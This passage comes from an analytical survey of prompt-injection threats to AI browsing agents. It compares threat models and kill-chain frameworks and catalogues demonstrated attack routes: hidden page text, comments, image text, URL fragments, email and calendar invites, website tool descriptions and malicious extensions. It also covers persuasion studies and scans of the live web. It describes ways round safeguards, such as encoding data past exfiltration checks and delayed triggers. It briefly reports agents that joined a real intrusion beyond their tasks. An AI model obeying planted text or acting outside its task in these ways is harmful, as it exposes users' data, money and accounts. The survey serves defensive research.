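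The zones also treat each website as a unit, although a single page may contain both trusted and hostile text. This makes the Instagram attack hard to classify. Trail of Bits defines INJECTION as data arriving from the external network, but the hostile message came from a site where the user had an account. Zverev and colleagues assign trust to individual page elements instead, using labels from the site's operator. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats content as untrusted if the site's owner cannot vouch for it, wherever it came from.

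### What three studies assume

A successful attack is most worrying if the attacker had little knowledge or access, but a defence is most convincing if it stopped an attacker who had a lot. Readers therefore need to check a study's assumptions before comparing its numbers with another's.

In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, SOPBench, the attacker doesn't know the agent's internals but can query it and use the actions and reasoning it shows to improve the attack. To simulate this, one language model wrote candidate injections, the team ran each against the agent, and a second model scored the results and diagnosed the failures. The next round started from the best candidates. In one setting, this process raised the leak rate from 42% to 84%.

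An attacker who has to write the text without any feedback from the agent, like the one in *WebTrap*, could not do this. Even Wang and colleagues used the automated method only on open-source agents. They had to operate Comet and ChatGPT Atlas by hand, so they tested those products only with manually written injections, running each combination of websites three times.

This approach measures how often particular attacks succeed against particular agents and models. It can show that an agent is vulnerable, but a low success rate doesn't show that the agent is safe, because a better attack might succeed more often. The rates may also change with the next model update.

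Zverev and colleagues give the attacker much more power over the model. Their "Byzantine adversary" chooses the model's output whenever untrusted content has influenced the input. The harness remains trustworthy and still checks every action. A defence that holds under these assumptions works no matter how easily the model can be fooled. Nikolić and colleagues make the same assumption about the model. A company can't use either result to estimate how often an attack would succeed against an ordinary agent.

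The tests come close to this worst case but do not fully reproduce it. In 50 of Zverev and colleagues' 56 attack scenarios, the attacker planted an instruction. When the instruction reached the main model, the test software replaced the model's choice with a fixed series of harmful actions. In the other six, the attacker planted false data that the agent needed for its task. The team could not predict which response to replace, so it used the model's real responses. For these six, the worst-case claim depends more on the reasoning behind the harness's rules than on the test.

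Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked whether the browser's design still keeps websites apart if an injection succeeds. They checked whether each agent could read frames and other tabs, see what the user had typed, and act on a page, but they did not try to write sophisticated injections. They could therefore say which products met the conditions for a cross-site attack, but not how likely one was to succeed.

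They completed such an attack only on ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode. For Gemini in Chrome, Claude and Comet, they found the necessary conditions but not a working injection. OpenAI declined their report because it lacked a complete attack, including the injection. Requiring a complete attack is a poor rule for threat modelling, though it may be reasonable for handling bug reports. A design that depends entirely on the model's resistance has a weakness even before someone finds the right wording. The study is also limited because it recorded only what the agents did, so it was often unclear whether an agent was unable to do something or had refused.

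### Trusting the browser, the user and the model

All three studies assume that the attacker can't reach some parts of the system, which may not be true in a real deployment. Iqbal and Zverev and colleagues both trust the browser. Trail of Bits warns that many agentic browsers use versions of Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security patches. An injection could then lead the agent to a page that attacks the browser itself.

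The user is another weak point. Zverev and colleagues assume an ideal user who can always tell a safe approval request from an unsafe one. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research in which people did not reliably notice or act on warnings. *WebTrap* assumes that the user checks only whether the task was completed, which is probably the most realistic assumption for an agent that people use to save time.

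Trusting the model can mean trusting its judgement or its intentions. Iqbal explicitly separates the two: the model has no intent to harm the user, but an attacker can make it follow any instruction it reads. Zverev and colleagues likewise list the model among the trusted parts, even though they assume the attacker can choose its output once it has read untrusted content. In Chrome's design, trust also depends on what a model has read. According to Parker, the model that plans actions is inherently vulnerable because it reads web pages, while a second model that reviews those actions is trusted because it reads only metadata about them.

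Most of these threat models thus assume that the agent has no aims of its own against its operator. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face shows that this assumption can fail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their tasks. Even the Byzantine adversary doesn't cover this case, because it controls the model only after untrusted content has reached the model. The rules that Zverev and colleagues tested allow consequential actions while the context is clean, so they would not stop a model that misbehaved on its own or a malicious router that replaced the model's answers.

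## Where does initial access end and post-exploitation begin?

Zverev and colleagues assume a worst case in which the attacker controls the model as soon as untrusted content reaches it. In practice, hostile text often fails to change a model's behaviour, so a threat model also has to define when initial access has occurred.

### The two-phase split

Mudryi and colleagues separate gaining a foothold from exploiting it, mainly to organise their advice, and list six kinds of defence under each heading. Their examples of post-exploitation are execution, defence evasion, data collection and exfiltration (sending stolen data somewhere the attacker can read it).

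The terms come from conventional security. The paper cites ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' goals and methods that the US nonprofit MITRE maintains. ATT&CK currently lists fifteen goals. Reconnaissance and resource development come before initial access, and the other twelve come after it. The two-phase split groups all twelve as post-exploitation.

A foothold is easier to recognise in a company network than in an agent. MITRE's examples are valid accounts and remote services, which may let an intruder return later. An attacker who posts a comment on a billing page has only the text of that comment, with no account on the agent and no code running in it. Mudryi and colleagues don't specify whether the foothold begins when the agent reads the text or when it follows the instructions in it.

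### The seven stages

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) divides an attack into seven stages. A kill chain is a list of the steps in an attack, which defenders can use to look for places to interrupt it. "Promptware" is the paper's term for prompts that behave like malware. The researchers reviewed 36 incidents and studies, and the last column below shows how many they marked as including each stage.

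| Stage | What happens | When an attack needs it | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile text, or an image or sound carrying instructions, enters the model's context | Always | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The attacker gets the model past its safety training or its system instructions | If the model would otherwise refuse | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The injected text makes the model reveal what it can reach | Optional | 1 |
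| Persistence | The instructions survive in the agent's memory or in data it retrieves | Only for command and control | 17 |
| Command and control | The agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | Optional | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users, applications or devices | Only if the goal lies beyond the first agent | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the result, such as stolen data or a payment | Always, if the attack is to achieve anything | 36 |

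Only one stage in the chain firmly depends on another. Command and control needs persistence, because otherwise the attacker has no lasting presence to send new orders to. Command and control also needs an agent that fetches untrusted data from the internet, which a browsing agent does by design.

Brodt and colleagues are less consistent about privilege escalation, which they equate with jailbreaking. They say the later stages depend on a successful jailbreak, but they also accept that initial access may be enough if the attacker asks for something the model would normally do. The second view fits browsing agents better. An agent that pays invoices has no reason to refuse a payment, so an attacker who supplies a different account number may not need to jailbreak it.

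McHugh (2026) therefore separates bypassing a model's refusals from abusing permissions that the agent already has in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*. McHugh classes EchoLeak, which used an email to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, mainly as permission abuse. Brodt and colleagues count EchoLeak as privilege escalation, so their 33 cases probably include several without a jailbreak in the strict sense.

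### Reading the text and obeying it

In the seven-stage model, initial access begins when the attacker sets out to plant the text and ends once the text is in the AI model's context, even if the AI model doesn't act on it. NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* describes an alternative with five stages: recon, poison, hijack, persist and impact. "Poison" means placing the text where the AI model will process it, and "hijack" is the point at which the text starts to steer the AI model's output.

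Suppose an attacker posts a comment on the printing company's billing page on Monday. On Friday the firm's owner asks the agent to pay the invoice, and the harness passes the page, including the comment, to the model. Brodt and colleagues consider initial access complete at this point. If the model then chooses to pay the attacker's account, NVIDIA would call that a hijack. If the model ignores the comment, the attacker has initial access but no control over the agent.

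Other definitions require the model to act on the injected prompt. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* describes injections as prompts that cause a model to act in unintended ways, and adds that they can provide a foothold for later steps. In *SoK*, a survey of prompt-injection datasets, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) also judge success by the model's response, so they would call an ignored comment a failed injection. In two public competitions whose entries they collected, only about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved the attacker's goal. Some of those entries may never have reached the model, but the figure still suggests that attackers often deliver a prompt without gaining control of the agent.

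Both boundaries are useful. A harness can record what it passed to the model, so a company can check its logs to see whether hostile text got in. It is harder to prove that the text changed the model's behaviour, particularly if the change was small, such as a preference for one hotel over another. However, the agent only becomes dangerous when it obeys the text, so a company that treated every hostile comment its agent read as a breach could end up investigating many that did no harm.

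### Why reconnaissance comes after entry

In an ordinary intrusion, attackers study their target before they break in. Brodt and colleagues put reconnaissance after entry because the injected text carries it out, by making the model report which files, tools and other agents are available. An outsider may have no way to see this information. The commenter on the billing page doesn't know which agent will read the comment or whether its user is logged in to a bank. The injected text could first have the agent report what it can do, then give instructions that depend on the answer.

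Part of the difference is terminology. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a counterpart of ATT&CK for AI systems, uses "reconnaissance" for gathering information to plan an operation and "discovery" for exploring a system after compromising it. Brodt and colleagues use "reconnaissance" for something closer to discovery. NVIDIA uses "reconnaissance" in the traditional sense, for an attacker who probes an application and studies its errors before planting anything. A threat model for a browsing agent needs both stages, since an attacker can often install the same product and practise on it first.

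Only one of the 36 cases, a 2024 demonstration against an AI-powered application, included reconnaissance by the prompt itself. That may reflect how researchers work more than what attackers need, because someone demonstrating a flaw in a named product already knows its tools and can write the steps in advance.

### Hard cases

An attacker can gain initial access and steal data with a single message, as in Mudryi and colleagues' experiment with the test credentials. The phases were still separate events, because the harness first passed the page to the model and later carried out the model's actions. A defender could have intervened at either point, but might not have had time to notice the entry and respond before the theft.

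The faulty domain check in Browser Use is harder to place because it belongs under both phases. An attacker could use it to bring the agent to a hostile page, which would be part of initial access. Once the attacker controls the agent, the same flaw could let the agent send data to a forbidden site, which would be part of post-exploitation.

Some instructions take effect only after a later trigger. Brodt and colleagues analyse *Invitation Is All You Need*, a 2025 demonstration against Google Assistant in which the attacker hid an instruction in the title of a calendar invitation. The assistant read the instruction when the user asked about upcoming events, but did nothing harmful until the user thanked it. It then opened a Zoom call that streamed video of the user.

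The delay helps the attacker get around harnesses that stop an agent from changing its plan while it handles untrusted data. The instruction takes effect later, when the agent is answering an ordinary message from its user, so a harness that checks only the action immediately after an untrusted page would miss it. Brodt and colleagues discuss this technique as a form of evasion within initial access, but list it under privilege escalation in their table.

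Some time may also pass before any model reads the text. MITRE's *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application* describes prompts that an attacker plants, for example by email, for an AI system to ingest later. An investigator may therefore need to know when the attacker planted the text, when the model read it and when the agent acted.

An attack on memory can reverse the order of the stages. Suppose an attacker breaks into a knowledge base that several agents share and adds an instruction. The instruction is now in lasting storage, although no agent has visited a hostile page. On Brodt and colleagues' definition, initial access is complete only when an agent loads the entry into its context, perhaps weeks later. McHugh records persistence separately from delivery, since the attacker writes the text at one time and the agent reads it at another. That seems clearer than forcing the attack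 into a sequence. A filter on web pages would not examine this text, so memory and shared files need their own checks.

It is also unclear how long injected instructions must last to count as persistent. Brodt and colleagues define persistence as survival beyond a single inference (one run of the model) and across sessions, but they count Reprompt, an attack on Microsoft Copilot whose instructions lasted only for the session. If survival beyond one run were enough, almost any injection into a browsing agent would qualify, because the harness runs the model again for each action and earlier pages may still be in the context. For these agents, it makes more sense to require that the instructions outlast the task or conversation.

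### Why planner-executor separation is hard to file

Mudryi and colleagues list planner-executor separation as a defence against initial access. In this design, one part of the agent plans from trusted input while another handles untrusted content. Hostile text still enters the agent, but it can't directly change the plan. Under the seven-stage definition of access, this defence seems to limit what the attacker can do after entry.

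The paper's choice makes sense if initial access means entering the planner. Mudryi and colleagues stress that the planner never receives raw untrusted content, so the attacker gains no foothold there. The executor does receive that content. The design therefore keeps the attacker out of the planner and limits the damage if the attacker enters the executor.

Other work shows the same disagreement. Brodt and colleagues classify plan-then-execute, a similar design, under initial access, although they acknowledge that injected text can still influence the data the agent passes to its tools. They also list CaMeL, a system that separates the user's request from untrusted data, as preventing initial access, while NVIDIA lists it among the defences against hijacking.

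The label matters because a company that thinks it has kept hostile text out may neglect its later controls. In the invoice task, the agent might follow a fixed plan to read the amount and account number from the bill and then pay. A hostile comment couldn't add a step to this plan, but it might still supply a false account number. The company would need a separate check on who receives the money.

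Mudryi and colleagues also list formal analysers, which check an agent's actions against written rules, as a defence in both phases, and cite the same work each time. As a defence against initial access, the analyser blocks forbidden actions before the harness executes them. As a post-exploitation defence, it stops private data from reaching an outside address. In both cases the analyser acts after the model has chosen a harmful action, so it doesn't keep the attacker's text out.

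### Are attacks covering more stages?

Brodt and colleagues' 36 cases date from February 2023 to January 2026. In the abstract, they report that "at least twenty-one" reached four or more stages. In the introduction, they report "at least fifteen", which matches the count for 2025–26 alone. Counting the rows of their table gives 22, of which 13 reached four stages and 9 reached five. No case reached six.

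| Period | Cases | Four or more stages | Five stages | Average number of stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 (58%) | 3 (25%) | 3.8 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 (71%) | 6 (29%) | 4.0 |

Most of the rise came between 2023 and 2024, and the average has hardly changed since, although the team describes a steady increase. The 2023 figures are also based on three cases. The team chose prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations. Elaborate attacks are more likely to become prominent, so the table can't show how far a typical attack gets.

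The total also depends on what counts as persistence. Brodt and colleagues include emails and documents that stay where the attacker put them and that the assistant can retrieve again. In those cases, the same object provides both initial access and persistence. If this kind of persistence were not counted, five cases would drop below four stages and the total would be 17.

The evidence for longer attacks is weaker for browsers. Of the review's eight browser and search cases, three reached four or more stages. One attack on Perplexity's Comet reached five, while another on AI browsers reached two. Still, the review shows that attackers can go well beyond causing one bad answer. None of the 2023 cases included persistence or lateral movement, but 17 later cases included persistence and 11 included lateral movement.

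### What the split is still good for

Brodt and colleagues offer their model as a tool for structured thinking. They don't claim that it covers every attack or that its boundaries are always sharp. Attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry out several at once. McHugh also treats the stages as optional and in no fixed order. Damianakis and Psounis instead classify injections by how the attacker constructs the text. This should help someone testing a filter, but it leaves out what the agent could do after an injection succeeds.

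Even the simple two-phase split is useful for that question. In *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a Lawfare article summarising the research, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues argue that current language models can't be made immune to prompt injection. They advise defenders to assume that attackers will get in and to interrupt the later stages. Mudryi and colleagues also advise assuming that some attacks will succeed.

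A team reviewing the invoice agent could sort its controls by whether they keep hostile text out, stop the model from following it, or limit the damage if the model does follow it. If none do the last, a single successful comment could be enough to lose the money. Brodt and colleagues found a similar imbalance in published defences. Much of the work addresses initial access and jailbreaking, but they found only three kinds of defence against lateral movement and none against reconnaissance.

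The seven stages are worth the extra detail when an agent has memory or can send messages. Brodt and colleagues note that an application vulnerable to injection is less risky if it offers an attacker no way to persist, spread or take high-impact actions. For an agent that starts afresh each time and can only read public pages, most of the later stages will need only short entries in the threat model.

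## By what routes do attackers get in?

Most attackers get in by placing text where the harness will pass it to the model. These routes differ mainly in where the attacker puts the text and what the user has to do before the agent reads it. Malicious extensions can instead send commands to the agent without manipulating the model.

The table below uses the layers of the MAESTRO framework. In the last column, a demonstration is an attack that researchers staged. A live attempt is hostile text that someone else put on a real website, whether or not any agent followed it.

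| Route | Layer touched first | What the user has to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page text, hidden or visible | 2 (data) | Send the agent to the page | Demonstrations, live attempts |
| Comment or review on a trusted site | 2 (data) | Give the agent a task on that page, such as a summary | Demonstrations, live attempts |
| Text in an image | 2 (data) | Have the agent look at the image or a screenshot | Demonstration, live attempt |
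| Web address read as page information (HashJack) | 2 (data) | Open the link, then ask the assistant something | Demonstration |
| Web address read as a request (CometJacking) | 3 (framework) | Click the link | Demonstration |
| Email or calendar invitation | 2 (data) | Ask the agent to check mail or events, or sometimes nothing | Demonstrations |
| Description of a tool that a site offers | 3 (framework) | Send the agent to the site | Warning from Chrome |
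| Malicious extension | 4 (infrastructure) | Install the extension | Demonstrations of hijacking, real thefts by other means |

### Page text and comments

An attacker who owns a page can make text transparent, shrink it to nothing or move it off the screen, so that people can't see it but an agent that reads the page's code still can. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a real page that used these methods. The page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments, and it contained 24 injection attempts, all meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve the scam. A browsing agent that opened the page could have read the same text, though it was not the target. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a deployed ad reviewer.

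A script on that page assembled some of the text in the browser after a delay, so a scanner that examined only the original source code would have missed it. A browsing agent normally runs a page's scripts before reading it, so it is more exposed to this technique than a simple crawler.

Visible text was the most common delivery method for injections in Unit 42's data, at 37.8%. On a site impersonating a betting company, the attacker used the footer to recommend the site as the only trusted source. Few people read footers, and a user who has handed the task to an agent may not look at the page.

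Attackers can also hide text in comments. In August 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, disclosed such an attack on Perplexity's Comet. They hid instructions behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment, and according to SlashGear's *AI Browsers Face A New Kind Of Attack*, the user had asked only for a summary of the page. Iqbal cites cases where hidden instructions in Reddit posts and comments made deployed agents leak one-time login codes and credit card numbers.

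*Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, an account by the disclosing team, mentions several disclosures besides the Comet flaw and notes that OpenAI adopted some of the team's recommendations for ChatGPT Atlas. But at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, researchers showed that a malicious social-media comment could still redirect Atlas, according to PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval*.

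### Text in images

Attackers can hide instructions in text that an agent reads from screenshots. Brave demonstrated this on Comet with text too faint for a person to notice, which the assistant extracted from a screenshot and treated as a command. The user had to take the screenshot and ask about it, but an agent that takes screenshots as part of its normal loop doesn't need the user to do this. Search Engine Journal's *Brave Reveals Systemic Security Issues In AI Browsers* covers the wider set of disclosures, which includes one about the agentic browser Fellou.

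Attackers have also used this technique outside the laboratory. The scam page for military glasses drew some of its text onto a canvas, an area of the page that holds pixels rather than readable code. Unit 42 notes that some AI tools read such text with character recognition. A filter that removes hidden elements from the page code would miss this text.

### Instructions in a web address

The HashJack attack puts instructions in the fragment, the part of a web address after the "#" sign. Browsers use fragments to jump to a section of a page and do not send them to the website's server. An attacker can add instructions to a genuine address this way and send the link to a victim. The link opens the genuine page, and the added text does not reach the site's owner or a filter that examines requests to the server. It reaches the AI assistant if the harness includes the full address in the context.

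Researchers at the security company Cato Networks demonstrated HashJack on Comet, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. Ynetnews' *Researchers uncover flaw letting hackers hijack AI browser assistants via legitimate websites* lists false information, data theft and credential harvesting among the possible results. The attack undermines the usual advice to check a link's domain before trusting it, because the domain is legitimate.

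CometJacking put instructions in a link's query, the part of the address after a question mark. Comet treated text there as a request to its assistant, so clicking a link containing the attacker's prompt had the same effect as typing it. In a demonstration by the browser security company LayerX, the agent collected Gmail messages and calendar details, encoded them to get past Comet's exfiltration checks, and sent them to an outside server. The attack needed only a single click, according to The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords*. Perplexity initially rejected LayerX's report as not applicable.

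These two routes should be easier to close than page text. An agent has to read a billing page to pay the bill, but it rarely needs the URL fragment, and a harness can refuse to treat any part of a link as the user's request.

### Email and calendar invitations

An attacker may need only the victim's email address to get in through an email or a calendar invitation. The agent reads the message or invitation when the user asks about new mail or the day's events.

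At Black Hat 2026, the security company Zenity showed attacks of this kind on Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot in Edge. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social post could start an attack without the victim clicking anything. One demonstrated attack on a user's password vault began with a calendar invitation. PointGuard AI adds that approval prompts did not reliably stop every chain of actions, and that the research did not confirm widespread exploitation. Zenity had been reporting individual flaws to vendors since late 2025, so some of the attacks may no longer work.

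Attacks often require very little action from the user, and they are coming to require even less. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that an injection may work without any direct input from the user. This matters more for assistants that start work unasked, such as OpenAI's Dots. If an assistant checks the inbox on its own, the attacker no longer has to wait for the user to ask it to.

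### Tools that websites offer to agents

WebMCP lets a website offer functions that an agent can call directly, instead of making it find the right buttons. The printing company's site could, for example, offer one function that lists unpaid invoices and another that downloads a receipt. Each function has a name, a description and a list of inputs, which the model uses to decide what to call.

A malicious site could describe one of its tools as showing an invoice when it approves a payment, or require inputs the task doesn't need, such as a home address. The description could also contain an instruction unrelated to the tool. This is still prompt injection, but the text arrives among the tool definitions, which the model normally uses as guidance on how to act. A harness that marks page text as untrusted would have to mark tool descriptions the same way.

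Chrome's guidance warns that attackers can manipulate agents through the tools the agents are built to trust, according to a June report (Montti, 2026, *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*). This warning is about a design and shouldn't count as evidence of attacks.

### Malicious extensions

An agent usually adds little to a malicious extension's power, but BragJack is an exception. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) describes how the company Forever Security used one extension to take control of AI features in those four browsers and in the Claude in Chrome extension.

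All five products have a component inside the browser that can see the screen and take actions, while the model runs on the vendor's servers. The component accepts commands from only one trusted web page, such as gemini.google.com for Chrome. Extensions can change web pages, but they aren't supposed to control the browser. In the attack, an extension combined two common permissions, one for changing pages and one for changing network traffic, to insert code into the trusted page. That code sent the component commands that appeared to come from the vendor.

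The results varied by product:

- **Comet:** direct the agent, read local files, take screenshots and list the sites the user had visited.
- **Chrome:** read local files, take screenshots, and switch on the camera and microphone, but not direct an agent.
- **Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome:** direct the agent, but not read local files.

The attack doesn't depend on fooling a model, so training models to resist prompt injection would not prevent it. The extension must already be running in the victim's browser. It is unclear whether a click is also needed, because the Hacker News article mentions a single click but its table lists all five attacks as needing none.

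Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed the one in Edge in July. The Chrome flaw received a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 and the Edge flaw only 4.2. The Chrome flaw may have scored higher because it exposed files, the camera and the microphone. If so, the scores give little weight to an attacker's control of an agent that can act in the user's accounts. The findings for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude are based on Forever Security's own account.

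Other researchers found simpler ways to attack Claude's extension. Manifold Security found that the extension waited for a click before starting any of nine built-in tasks but didn't check that the click was real (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). Another extension could fake the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. If the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, this happened silently. CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension* describes a separate vulnerability, found by LayerX, that also let any other extension hijack the assistant.

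These were all demonstrations, but malicious extensions are common enough to make the first step realistic. Zanki (2026) reported live examples in August in *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads*. LayerX's *How We Discovered A Campaign of 16 Malicious Extensions* describes a group of extensions built to steal ChatGPT accounts, and Security Boulevard's *Widely Used Malicious Extensions Steal ChatGPT, DeepSeek Conversations* (2025) reports that others stole users' chats. The attackers in these cases took money, accounts and conversations without having to hijack an agent.

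### Persuasion

In many of the attacks above, the attacker disguises an instruction by hiding it or making it look as if it came from someone else. An attacker can also use persuasion, which gives the agent a reason to comply with a request that may be in plain view. The two often occur together. *Agentic AI Browsers Exploited by “PromptFix” Trick Technique* (Alger, 2025) describes Guardio Labs' PromptFix demonstration, in which a fake CAPTCHA check carried the malicious instructions. Disguise and persuasion still need separate treatment because removing hidden text does not stop a visible, persuasive request.

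*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes LayerX's BioShocking test, published in June 2026, in which a malicious page presented a puzzle game that rewarded deliberately wrong answers. Once the agent had solved the puzzle, the game's next instruction was to open another page and copy the contents of a text box. That page redirected to the user's work repository on GitHub, and the agent copied login credentials from it and sent them to the attacker.

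All six tools that LayerX tested (ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Claude's extension, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma) did this, and none flagged it as a violation of its rules. The credentials were in a harmless test file. LayerX said that OpenAI fixed the problem, Anthropic's attempted fix failed, and Perplexity closed the report without acting. The other three companies did not reply.

LayerX concluded that an agent stops applying its safety limits once it believes its surroundings are fictional. This is plausible, but the reported test doesn't establish it. Mascellino's article mentions no comparison in which the agents received the same request without the game. The redirect also hid the text box's real location, so the agents may have failed partly because the request looked innocent. The result does show that the six products had no effective check between reading a private repository and sending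 its contents elsewhere.

### Testing persuasion systematically

*When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, January 2026) reports a more controlled study, which combined five kinds of persuasion with four harmful goals. The persuasion relied on a trusted identity, urgency, social proof, a reward, or an extra step that seemed to belong to the task. The goals were to make the agent grant unnecessary permissions, download a malicious file, disclose personal details, or disclose sensitive data such as a card number.

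The team also varied two kinds of consistency. Environment consistency, α, is 0 if the page contradicts what the agent already knows and 1 if it does not. A message from a misspelled bank domain would score 0. Intention consistency, γ, is −1 if the harmful action conflicts with the user's goal, 0 if it seems to fit but goes too far, and +1 if it fits fully. The study excludes the case where α is 1 and γ is +1 because it involves no deception, leaving five combinations. The team combined these with 20 pairs of persuasion and goal and five settings, such as shopping and job applications, to make 500 tasks.

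Five open-source agents, all using GPT-4o, attempted the tasks on purpose-built pages. An attack counted as successful if the agent's action log contained the harmful step, such as typing the card number supplied for the test. The average success rate was 67.5%, ranging from 62.6% for Skyvern-AI to 72.0% for LiteWebAgent. Averages across the five agents show what mattered most:

| Harmful action compared with the user's goal | Page contradicts known facts (α = 0) | Page does not contradict them (α = 1) |
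|---|---|---|
| Conflicts (γ = −1) | 53.4% | 55.4% |
| Seems to fit but goes too far (γ = 0) | 72.4% | 75.2% |
| Fits (γ = +1) | 81.0% | Not an attack |

Attacks succeeded about 20 percentage points less often when they conflicted with the user's goal, but only two or three points less often when they contradicted known facts. The agents seem to have checked whether an action suited the task but hardly checked who was requesting it. In the invoice task, a request to confirm the firm's bank details on a lookalike page would be more dangerous than a request to install software, because it fits the agent's task.

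The extra step (76.0%) and the trusted identity (75.8%) were the most effective kinds of persuasion, and urgency (62.6%) was the least effective. Removing words such as "official" and "government" from the trusted-identity pages reduced success by an average of 14.3%. The agents granted unnecessary permissions in 80.9% of cases but disclosed sensitive data in 56.4%. They explicitly refused in 72.4% of the failed attacks. Most of the others failed because the agent got stuck or made a mistake, so a more capable agent might have completed some of them.

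Much of this success apparently comes from agents' tendency to complete whatever form is in front of them, rather than from persuasion. In a follow-up test on a course registration form, the agents took the harmful step 55.0% of the time without added persuasion, and 78.4% of the time when the wording presented the step as part of the registration. The reported percentages all match multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests only about twelve runs per agent for each wording.

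The team also copied pages from 26 real websites into a local test environment and added pop-ups using the strongest combinations. The attack success rate was 12.4% lower there, but still above 70% after excluding failures caused by the agents' own limitations. Because the researchers controlled the copies, the result is not evidence of attacks on the live web. GPT-4o is also well behind the models in current products, and the study can't show how often the same attacks would succeed against those models.

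### What researchers have found on live websites

Three studies from 2026 searched for injections that other people had planted. In April, Google reported scans of Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion pages each month. The team searched for typical injection phrases, had Gemini classify the matches, and reviewed the results by hand. Many of the matches were harmless articles about prompt injection.

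Among the real injections, Google found pranks, requests to add context to AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, and attempts to keep AI systems away. Only a small number aimed to steal data, and these were less sophisticated than researchers' published attacks. Some injections tried to make an assistant delete the user's files, but Google thought they were unlikely to work. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the counts, so the increase could be from a very small number.

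Unit 42 analysed detections in its own security data. It also published shares without a total:

- 28.6% of the attackers' goals were irrelevant output.
- 14.2% were destruction of data.
- 9.5% were getting past AI content moderation.

Four of Unit 42's twelve detailed cases tried to make an agent spend money, including one that requested a $5,000 payment through PayPal. Unit 42 concluded that attackers are actively weaponising the technique, which sounds more alarming than Google's report of limited sophistication. This is partly because Unit 42 rated severity by the harm an injection would cause if it worked, while Google also considered whether it was likely to work. Under Unit 42's approach, a crude line telling an AI to delete its database counts as critical.

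For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 Common Crawl for 3,963 phrases. They checked 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The true number is probably higher, because the search would have missed injections worded differently. Two further sources, which scan internet-connected servers, brought the total to about 15,400.

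Site operators placed 80.6% of the Common Crawl injections. Comments and other user posts accounted for only 1.8%, or 220 injections, even though researchers have shown how effective that route can be. Many of the injections were defensive. Across all sources, about 4,000 were meant to protect a site's data and 3,000 to identify AI bots, compared with about 1,500 meant to manipulate a reputation. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers.

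Many of these injections would probably never reach a browsing agent. Nearly 45% of those from Common Crawl were in HTTP headers, which a server sends alongside the page and which an agent reading page code or screenshots would not normally see. Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages containing injections. Smaller models given plain text complied with the injections in up to 8% of trials, but compliance was 0.2% to 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. Summarising a page is simpler than acting on it, so these figures don't measure the risk of an unwanted payment.

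Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint also found real injections while searching public websites. Neither Google nor Unit 42 identifies a person who lost money or data because of one. A web scan can detect an injection, but finding out whether an agent obeyed it would require records from the agent's vendor or the victim's accounts. Google's scan also excluded most social media, and a scan of public pages can't cover private email or calendars, which carried several of the most serious demonstrated attacks.

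## How often do attacks get in, and what lowers the rate?

Researchers estimate how often agents obey hostile text by running their own attacks on them, mostly on simulated websites. They report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that reach the attack's goal as the test defines it.

### What a success rate counts

The definition of success matters because most attacks take several steps. If a comment on the printing company's billing page tells the agent to change the email address on the owner's account, the agent has to leave the invoice, open the settings page, find the right field, type the new address and save it. It may get lost in the settings or stop following the comment's instructions halfway. A test that counts the first wrong click as a success will report a much higher rate than one that checks whether the address changed.

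Completed attacks are the better measure of harm from today's agents. Attacks that stop after the first step are still worth counting, because some agents accept the attacker's goal and fail only because they can't operate a form. A more capable agent might complete those attacks.

WASP (Evtimov and colleagues, 2025) is an early benchmark in which the attacker is an ordinary user of a simulated GitLab or Reddit site. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) describes WASP's attacks as fixed templates in hand-picked locations. Agents typically carried out only part of the attack, often a simple action such as clicking a malicious link.

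Two studies from 2026 compared stronger attacks with WASP's templates. The first three rows of the table below come from *WebTrap* and cover its longest tasks on a simulated GitLab site. The other rows come from Syros and colleagues.

| Attack | Agent or model | Started on the attacker's goal | Completed it |
|---|---|---|---|
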